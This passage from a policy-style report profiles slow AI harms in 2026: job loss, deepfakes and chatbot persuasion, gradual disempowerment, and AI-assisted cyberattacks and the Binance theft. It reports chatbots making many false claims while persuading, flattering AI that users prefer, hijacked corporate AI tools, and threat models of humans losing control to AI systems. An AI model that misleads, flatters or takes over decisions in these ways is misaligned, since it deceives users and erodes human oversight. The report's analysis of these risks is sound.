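| Fewer openings for young people in AI-exposed jobs | 3 | 2 | Yes | No | In total |
| A mass layoff that an employer attributes to AI | 1 | 0 | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

The missing openings score 3 for spread because nobody could list the people whom employers would have hired. A lower score might be reasonable if young graduates are considered a definable group. The delay scores 2 because almost three years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the first clear evidence of a gap. The actor is known "in total" because only a few companies develop the leading AI models, although nobody can say who is responsible for any particular job that was never advertised.

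When governments limited CFCs in 1987, their proof of harm was about as weak as it is now for job displacement by AI, and they also knew which companies to regulate. But they could ask those companies to make a substitute for CFCs. An employer that uses AI to save on wages has no reason to want a substitute that saves less.

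## Erosion of shared knowledge

An advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Texas seat in the US Senate in 2026, showed an AI-generated scene of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender. Talarico never gave the speech. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, quotes the political scientist Travis Ridout, who worries more broadly that voters may conclude "I don't know what to believe anymore" and stop believing anything.

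The advertisement is a single fabrication with a date, a victim and a known sponsor. The epistemic erosion that worries Ridout has none of these, so the two need separate profiles, as a mass layoff and an unadvertised vacancy did.

### Fabrications that investigators can trace

In January 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Investigators traced the calls to a political consultant. Less than three weeks after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission announced that existing robocall law covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant $6 million. In Oregon, officials are investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary, broke a state law by failing to disclose AI in campaign videos (OPB,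 2026).

Other fabrications are harder to trace. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 false stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. OpenAI could see this activity because the operatives used its service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no company would have had records of it.

### Cheap fakes and doubted evidence

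The Iranian operation also shows how single fabrications could add up to a general decline in shared knowledge. Writing 100 plausible articles no longer takes a staff of writers, but checking them still takes people time. A reader who learns that a local newspaper printed stories by imaginary reporters has some reason to doubt its real reporters too. Chatbots are not yet much help with checking. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which most popular chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

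Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can also dismiss real evidence as fake. During the 2024 presidential campaign, a claim went viral that Kamala Harris had faked photographs of a large crowd beside her plane, although thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage that a dishonest politician gains from such doubts the "liar's dividend".

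Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by calling real scandals fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants read about a real scandal or watched a video of it, then saw the politician's response. Politicians who called the story false gained support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched the video. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was common, so denying a real video may work better now.

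### Persuasion by chatbots

Chatbots seem to persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of factual claims quickly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one point.

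The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers estimated that in the most persuasive set-ups, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, compared with an average of about six claims and 16% wrong. That is six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. The falsehoods may be only a side effect, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

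A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. When AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The people being persuaded could hardly tell when a claim was false, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other party had lied.

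Most of this persuasion had worn off five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people may argue with a chatbot for that long outside a paid study. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) raises another doubt about experiments in which chatbots promoted candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The participants, including 2,306 Americans, knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

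Even if chatbots change few votes, they could affect what people know. If two parties use equally persuasive chatbots, their effects on the vote may roughly cancel out, but each party's voters may still come away believing different false claims. Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

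### Relying on the same few models

Few people seem to use chatbots for political news so far. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an audit in which chatbots answered most questions about when, where and how to vote accurately about 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish.

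An accurate chatbot can still make a society's knowledge more fragile. Suppose a town's voters get information from 100 sources that make different mistakes. A voter who has the wrong polling date will probably hear the right one from a neighbour. If all the voters ask the same model instead and it gets the date wrong, the neighbours will confirm the mistake.

People may also lose the ability to check what a model tells them, or never acquire it. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did about as well on the exam as those who had never had AI, so the damage seems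 to depend on how people use the tool.

The evidence on adults' critical thinking is weaker. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show that AI changed how people think. Checking less can also be reasonable when a tool is reliable, as a calculator usually is.

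### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 US midterms were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 video ads made at least partly with AI. Only 27% carried a disclaimer, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The others were not necessarily illegal or deceptive, because many states require no disclaimer and some campaigns used AI only for stock footage such as a handshake. The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher than 73%. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*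 (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) explains that the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers, so they were more likely to miss ads without one.

These advertisements do not seem to have decided the elections. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that Talarico won in Texas even though he was among the candidates deepfakes targeted most. His win is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many votes he would have won without the deepfakes, and Republicans did badly across the country. But it fits an earlier review of the evidence from 2024, Simon and Altay's (2025) *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, which concluded that traditional sources of influence had mattered much more than generative AI.

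Fabrications might change few votes. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. False news also reaches people unevenly. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 campaign. Those users had probably sought out such material because they already agreed with it.

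The sceptics are probably right about elections so far. Their evidence is less informative about a slow loss of trust, because most of these studies look for changes in votes or opinions over weeks or months. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reports that experts think the real harm is deeper divisions and lower trust. That may be true, but it is much harder to test than the earlier warnings about elections, and people who made those warnings should not treat it as a safe position to fall back on.

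### The missing baseline

No agreed measure of a society's epistemic health exists to play the part that global temperature plays for climate, and each of the obvious candidates could mislead:

| Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Trust in news media | People may trust bad sources or distrust good ones |
| Accuracy of factual beliefs | Accuracy could rise while people lose the ability to check for themselves |
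| Ability to tell true news from false | The score depends on which stories researchers choose |
| Agreement between political camps | Both camps may agree on something false |

Trust in the news media is the measure with the longest record. In 2025, Gallup found that 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully and accurately, down from about 70% in the 1970s. But the figure had already fallen to 32% by 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Attributing the latest decline to AI requires an estimate of how far trust would have fallen anyway.

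Tests of how well people judge news come closer to measuring what matters. Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined 67 papers covering about 194,000 people in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and they were somewhat better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. This suggests that excessive doubt may be at least as serious a problem as gullibility. A government could repeat such a test every year, but it would need new stories each time, and nobody could be sure that the stories from 2036 were as hard to judge as those from 2026.

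Counting incidents does not solve the problem either. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, warns that the videos are eroding voters' trust, but a count of videos cannot show how much trust voters have lost.

### What governments have regulated

Governments have acted most firmly on fabrications that harm a recognisable person. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude images of a 14-year-old girl in Texas. She and her mother campaigned for a law. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and the United States adopted it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the consent of the person shown, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

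The European Union went further and banned the tools themselves. An amendment to its AI Act prohibits "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment took effect in July, about half a year after Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

Having a named victim is not always enough to bring about a ban. Greenwood reports a survey in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to show opponents saying things they never said. Yet no federal law bans such videos or requires campaigns to label them. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* reports that more than 30 states have rules on AI-generated media in political advertising, most of which require only a label. WashU Law's *Political Media* notes that a court blocked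 a stricter California law in October 2024. American courts strongly protect political speech, and hardly anyone would want to extend that protection to fake nudes of schoolchildren. The law therefore treats the two kinds of fakes differently partly because a ban on political fakes could also restrict other political speech.

The general decline has no comparable rule. Europe's Digital Services Act comes closest, since it requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to "civic discourse". But it sets no limit like the 2°C one for warming, and such a limit would be hard to write without a way to measure the decline. Labels on AI-made content may do little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelled messages were just as persuasive as unlabelled ones. A warning may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political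 persuasion* (2026) found some protection when people read a short general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views.

### Failing to recognise a disaster

The erosion of shared knowledge could also slow governments' responses to other AI harms. An event can draw attention to a harm only if people believe the event happened. In 1989, television viewers had little reason to doubt the pictures of the Exxon Valdez spill. Suppose an AI-run attack now shuts down a hospital network, and a nurse films patients being moved by torchlight. Supporters of the company that developed the AI call the video fake, other people circulate fabricated videos, and each political camp settles on a different cause, as happened with the origin of COVID-19. By the time investigators publish their findings, the policy window may have closed.

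Fabricated disasters could have a similar effect. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes until officials denied the story. After several false alarms like this, people might reasonably wait before reacting to a real disaster.

This feedback is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and it has limits. Hospitals keep patient records and investigators can examine a network whatever the public believes. A government can also act on their findings even if many voters reject them. The feedback probably matters most for harms that leave little physical evidence, including the erosion of shared knowledge itself.

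### Harm profile

| Harm, late 2026 | Spread | Delay | Harm established? | Cause established? | Actor known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-made nude image of a named person | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Often |
| A deepfake of a candidate in a campaign advertisement | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General decline of trust and independent judgement | 3 | 3 | No | No | Partly |

The deepfake's grades are for the harm to the candidate. If the harm is instead that voters believed the video, the grade for spread rises to 3, because nobody can identify which voters it misled. The general decline gets 3 for delay because people may not notice it until they can no longer agree on the evidence for it.

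The erosion of shared knowledge has many more contributors than nuclear test fallout had in 1963. A few companies develop the main chatbots, and governments could regulate how those chatbots persuade people and answer questions, but such rules would not stop a politician from calling a real photograph fake.

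## Gradual disempowerment

Workers need bargaining power to win protection from AI, and voters need to agree on some facts to get their government to act. If AI weakens both bargaining power and agreement on facts at once, people may lose much of their ability to respond to either problem. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this process gradual disempowerment in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper. They argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden loss of control, because AI systems could do what their operators ask and still leave people with less and less say.

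### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that companies have needed workers, and governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough faces strikes, emigration and mutinies. Culture has also depended on people, because they wrote the songs and sermons, and beliefs that ruined their believers tended to die out.

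AI could remove organisations' need for people. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by a careers charity, says that the first organisations to hand decisions to AI would succeed. A financial firm whose AI trades better than people makes money, so its rivals copy it. Later, a company board that overrules its AI may see the share price collapse, and officials may no longer understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. Nobody in this account sets out to take power from people. Organisations pursue profit, votes or audience figures, and these goals match people's interests less closely once the organisations no longer depend on people.

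Changes in one area then make changes in the others harder to correct. People without wages have less money to influence companies and politicians. A government that depends on AI firms will be slower to regulate the media those firms supply. If people learn from that media to see human decisions as slow and unreliable, they may not ask the government to protect their role in making decisions.

### A state that lives on company taxes

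Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on companies. Over fifteen years, AI replaces most workers. Wage taxes fall to $10 billion, but AI firms are so profitable that company taxes rise to $110 billion. The government now collects 20% more and pays every adult a generous income, so most voters are content.

Then the largest AI firm, which pays a third of all company taxes, asks for farmland and cheap electricity for new data centres. Local residents object. A month-long general strike would now cost the government less than $1 billion in wage taxes, down from almost $7 billion fifteen years earlier. If the firm moved abroad, the government would lose about $37 billion a year, almost a third of its revenue, some of which funds the residents' incomes. Ministers may want to help the residents and still side with the firm.

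Voters can replace the ministers, but the next government will face the same choice. It may also have to ask the firm's own AI what refusing would cost, because the treasury no longer employs enough economists to work it out.

Oil states are the closest real example, and the evidence from them is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so good institutions may protect a country for a long time. But even the richest oil states need people for their police and armies, and sufficiently capable AI might replace them too.

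### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Gradual disempowerment need not end in a sudden disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. By contrast, Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slow process that ends suddenly.

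Kasirzadeh calls an existential risk *decisive* if it consists of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, by seizing every resource it can reach. An *accumulative* risk comes from many AI systems that each cause smaller disruptions. These disruptions interact and gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to that of greenhouse gases, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

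Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because few people trust official information, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

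A slow harm and a sudden one can therefore be part of the same process. Like other focusing events, the cyberattack would have a date and obvious victims, but it would come when governments were least able to respond. It might also draw attention to the wrong cause. An inquiry into the blackout would probably recommend better protection for power grids, even if the blackout had led to a collapse because of distrust and unemployment.

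The example is less convincing as evidence that the slow damage matters. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but an attack that blacks out three continents is not modest and might devastate a healthy society too. She also considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. That is true, but those connections also helped the world recover from COVID-19, because countries used them to share data and vaccines.

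### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises both papers. He accepts that AI may displace people and that some paths may end in disempowerment, but disputes that displacement would lead to a smooth drift that meets little opposition. He argues that both papers include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects feedback in the other direction as well, because people who lose work or freedom interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

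This criticism is partly fair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, but they start only after the power fails and only deepen the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt because they assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. But Jedlička's examples do not show that resistance works. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the mills kept their machines. Jedlička also notes that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. The success of resistance may therefore depend largely on whether people resist while employers and governments still need them.

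If Jedlička is right, the harm would also become easier to see. A general strike happens at a particular time and place, and it could make a slow loss of influence a higher priority, which statistics rarely do.

Voters can sometimes correct a government that relies too much on machines. From 2016 the Australian government used an automated calculation, with little human checking, to decide whether people had been overpaid benefits. Under the scheme, known as Robodebt, it sent unlawful demands for repayment to more than 400,000 people. Many of them complained, journalists and lawyers took up their cases, and the government abandoned the method in late 2019. But each recipient could contest a specific debt, which is much easier than contesting a general decline in influence.

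David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that elections will be enough. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he predicted that politicians would promise to protect jobs and keep people in charge, but that competition would leave them no workable way to do so. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that AI-made culture could change what people want, so that they never feel the loss that would make them vote against it or boycott the companies responsible. This is possible but very hard to test, because if contented voters count as evidence of disempowerment, almost nothing could count against it. Every generation's values differ from those of its parents, so it may be more useful to ask whether people could still change course if they wanted to.

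The objection about owners and rulers is harder to answer. Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that when wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Davidson does not see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost power, especially if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

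Duvenaud replies that owning everything has not always been enough to keep one's position. English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but largely missed out on the new wealth, and kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. But the monarchy is a poor example of quiet decline. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his powers and was executed, and James II lost his throne to an invasion. Both noticed what was happening and resisted, as Davidson and Jedlička would expect, but they still lost. Duvenaud concedes that people might indefinitely keep collecting a small share of the wealth machines produce.

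It may matter little to an unemployed clerk whether power has passed to AI systems or to the owners of AI companies. It matters more to a government or court that wants to intervene, because a small group of owners would be much easier to identify and regulate than a broad shift of power to AI systems.

Davidson also argues that a gradual harm gives people time to understand it and respond. Climate change shows that governments can have decades of warning and still do too little. With gradual disempowerment, they might have AI to help them find solutions, but they would have to trust its advice about whether they were relying on it too much.

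### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies would need something to measure, but *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, finds that no widely accepted measure exists and proposes three. All three concern *decisive coalitions*, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. The measures are how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and who belongs to the smallest ones.

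Imagine a council's planning committee of five people that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a decision, and there are ten possible groups of three. If the council gives two seats to AI systems, only one of those groups is all human, so people can outvote the AI systems only if all three agree. If it gives a third seat to an AI system, the three systems can decide everything without a human vote.

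An AI system can also gain influence without a vote, for example by choosing which planning applications the committee sees. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as a separate path to disempowerment, which counting seats would not detect. They recommend that organisations track who makes their decisions over time and check whether they still have the staff and knowledge to take decisions back from AI. Their proposal is a framework for collecting data, so it does not yet show how much influence people have lost.

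The largest set of measurements concerns individuals. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for three warning signs: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, the user left moral judgements to Claude, or the user let Claude make personal decisions. Some users, for example, asked dozens of times what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answers word for word.

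Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But if a service had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 severe cases a day. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed.

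Users rated the worrying conversations more favourably than average. This fits a version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson finds more plausible, in which companies sell flattering AI because customers prefer it to truthful AI. The ratings may also just mean that people like handing over decisions they find difficult.

These results do not show whether society is losing influence over its institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual losses could affect society through work. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, but what they produce does not reflect human values, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want. Something similar could happen in politics. In one of the paper's examples of individual disempowerment, someone who wants to save a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment, and the comment does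 not express what the person thinks. One such comment hardly matters, but if most comments were like this, officials could hold a well-attended consultation and learn little about what residents wanted.

Another measure, *empowerment*, comes from information theory. It is the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens afterwards, or roughly how much the outcome depends on what the person does. If four buttons lead to four different rooms, a person's choice of button can convey two bits of information about where they will end up. If an assistant redirects every button to the same room, the figure falls to zero. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses this measure to show that an AI assistant can reduce a bystander's influence while it helps someone else. Nobody has a practical way to list all the actions and outcomes open to a whole society, so the measure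 is easier to apply to simulations than to real political institutions.

Estimates of how fast institutions lose their abilities still depend on assumptions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, based on research into outsourcing and forgotten skills. That loss alone would halve capacity in a little over eight years. The paper also tests rates from 3% to 15%, which give halving times from about 23 years down to about four, a range too wide for a government to plan around.

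### Comparison with climate change

| | Climate change | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Global temperature and greenhouse gas levels | No agreed measure |
| Cause | Mainly greenhouse gases from human activity | AI might add to older causes, such as lobbying and concentrated wealth |
| Reversibility | Partial | Probably easy at first, perhaps impossible later |
| Point of danger | Uncertain, but governments have agreed on limits | Unknown, with no agreed limit |
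| Effect on the institutions that must respond | Mostly indirect | Direct |

The lack of a measure also makes the cause harder to establish. If a survey found that citizens had less influence over their government in 2035 than in 2025, researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of party funding or weaker unions. Climate scientists can model a world without emissions, but nobody has a similarly reliable model of a society without AI.

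Warming is partly reversible, since temperatures should roughly stop rising once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, although melted ice sheets would not return for thousands of years. Disempowerment may be more reversible in its early stages. A ministry that regrets automating its decisions can rehire officials it dismissed a year ago, but after twenty years they will have retired and nobody will have trained their successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accordingly treats greater automation as insufficient evidence of permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

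Nobody knows how much influence people can lose before they reach that point. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, every group failed to prevent a shared loss when its members did not know how much they had to contribute. Governments could fail in a similar way over AI, because each can assume that automating one more department will not take people past that point. But a country that keeps people in charge of its courts and ministries, like one that retrains its clerks, gets much of the benefit itself, so it has a stronger reason to act alone than it does on emissions. That reason weakens if it expects countries that automate faster to overtake it.

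Governments could also choose a limit without knowing exactly where the danger begins, as they did with the 2°C limit on warming. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure. A rule that no group of AI systems may approve a military strike without a human vote would be somewhat arbitrary, and officials might approve whatever the AI recommended. But other governments could at least discuss whether a country had such a rule, which they cannot do with a vague promise to preserve human influence.

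The most worrying difference from climate change is that gradual disempowerment would weaken the parliaments, unions and independent experts that people would need to stop it. A hotter world is poorer and more dangerous, but its parliaments can still pass laws to cut emissions. Waiting for better evidence is therefore riskier than it was for climate change, even though the evidence for gradual disempowerment is much weaker.

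### Harm profile

| Harm and date of grading | Spread | Delay | Harm established? | Cause established? | Actor known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loss of human influence, late 2026 | 3 | 3 | No | No | Partly |
| Unlawful Robodebt demands, late 2019 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario, 2040 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

For Robodebt, the question about cause refers to automation instead of AI. The blackout's grades cover only the cyberattack and the power cuts. They exclude the damage that built up beforehand because its profile would be much the same as that of the general loss of influence.

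That general loss scores 3 for delay because people may recognise it only once they can no longer reverse it. The actor is only partly known. Governments could regulate the few companies that develop the most capable AI, but thousands of employers, ministries and broadcasters would each decide when to stop relying on people. Each could truthfully blame competition from the others.

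## Misuse: cyberattacks, fraud and engineered pandemics

Every misuse incident starts with someone who means to do harm or profit from it, whereas people could lose influence to AI without anyone intending it. Even so, misuse is often no easier to trace than the slower harms, because the culprit stays anonymous or investigators cannot tell whether AI made any difference. The victims may be one company or millions of people, so misuse needs several profiles.

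### The attacks of autumn 2026

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) received fewer than 200 reports of leaks through unauthorised access in each month from April to June, and 303 in September. It then received 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in spring.

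Nobody knows how much of this increase is due to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, links many of the breaches to AI tools, but the commission's figures do not show how the hackers got in. The figures also count reports rather than attacks, so a few large attacks could explain part of the rise. If hackers break into a cloud provider that serves 100 companies, the provider and its customers may all report the same break-in.

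British and American agencies connect AI to the attacks more directly. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers combine software for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC had seen the attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses, but the agents search more thoroughly than people do and cost little to run.

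The FBI warned on 5 December that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the term a presidential order tells US agencies to use for AI. The FBI named no victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). For now, investigators can often recognise these tools by the large amount of conspicuous network traffic they generate. The NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter, which would make it harder to tell whether AI was involved.

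Fraud can make the harm from a data breach slower and harder to trace. Between April and mid-October, hackers obtained about 260 million personal records in Japan, roughly twice the country's population, with many people counted more than once, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Suppose a retailer, a restaurant chain and an airline all leak the same woman's details. The following spring, a caller who knows her address and her recent flights persuades her to transfer her savings. She can't tell which leak helped the caller, or whether the voice was human.

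A large fraud against one company is much easier to trace. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after fraudsters used AI to imitate colleagues on a video call, and Arup knew exactly what it had lost and how.

### How people get used to attacks

On one Wednesday in late October, a life insurer, a discount retailer, a video game publisher and a university in Japan all announced possible leaks. Two days later, so did an airline, a restaurant chain and the company behind the Muji shops. In a quiet month, any of these might have been a national story. With 52 reports a day, newspapers can cover only the largest breaches and print the total for the rest. Officials therefore see hundreds of sudden events as a statistic, and Kingdon thought statistics seldom win attention without a push.

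People's sense of what is normal also changes. Moore and colleagues (2019) examined more than two billion Twitter posts and found that Americans commented less on unusual temperatures as those temperatures recurred. They seemed to base their idea of normal weather on only the previous two to eight years. If people judge cyberattacks in the same way, they will soon forget what was normal in spring 2026. After a few years at October's pace of about 1,600 reports a month in Japan, a month with 1,500 would seem like an improvement, although it would be about nine times the figure for April 2026.

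By 12 October 2026, Japan's ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*), and the government announced emergency measures within four weeks. Officials had responded similarly to swine influenza and Ebola because cases rose so quickly. A wave of attacks may therefore open a policy window while the numbers are climbing, and that window could close when they level off, even at a very high level.

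### The Binance theft

On 29 October hackers took only minutes to steal $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed a North Korean group that had taken $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025 (ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026)). People are still arguing about what AI had to do with the theft.

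Some commentators blamed AI before the facts were known. Four days after the theft, the South Korean lawyer Lee (2026) wrote in the column *AI & Law* that the use of AI was unconfirmed but likely, given how well protected such an exchange should be. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026)), an explanation that suits him because the company he founded had just lost $6.3 billion.

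According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), Binance said its investigation found months of preparation, including fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and the hijacking of internal AI tools. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked AI was the only new element and that the hackers could have done the rest without AI. Earlier thefts support his argument. In March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, North Korean hackers reportedly used a fake job offer to steal about $600 million from the network behind an online game.

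The right policy depends on what role AI played in the theft. If the hackers relied on a capable AI model to plan it, governments might want to restrict access to such models. If they got in through Binance's own AI tools, the obvious remedy is for companies to give those tools fewer permissions. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were "vibe coding"*, blames staff who let AI write software for them, which is a matter for Binance's managers.

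The theft also caused little disruption for its size. Most customers lost no money, because Binance promised to reimburse them in full and had replaced 98% of the missing assets by 3 November.

### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

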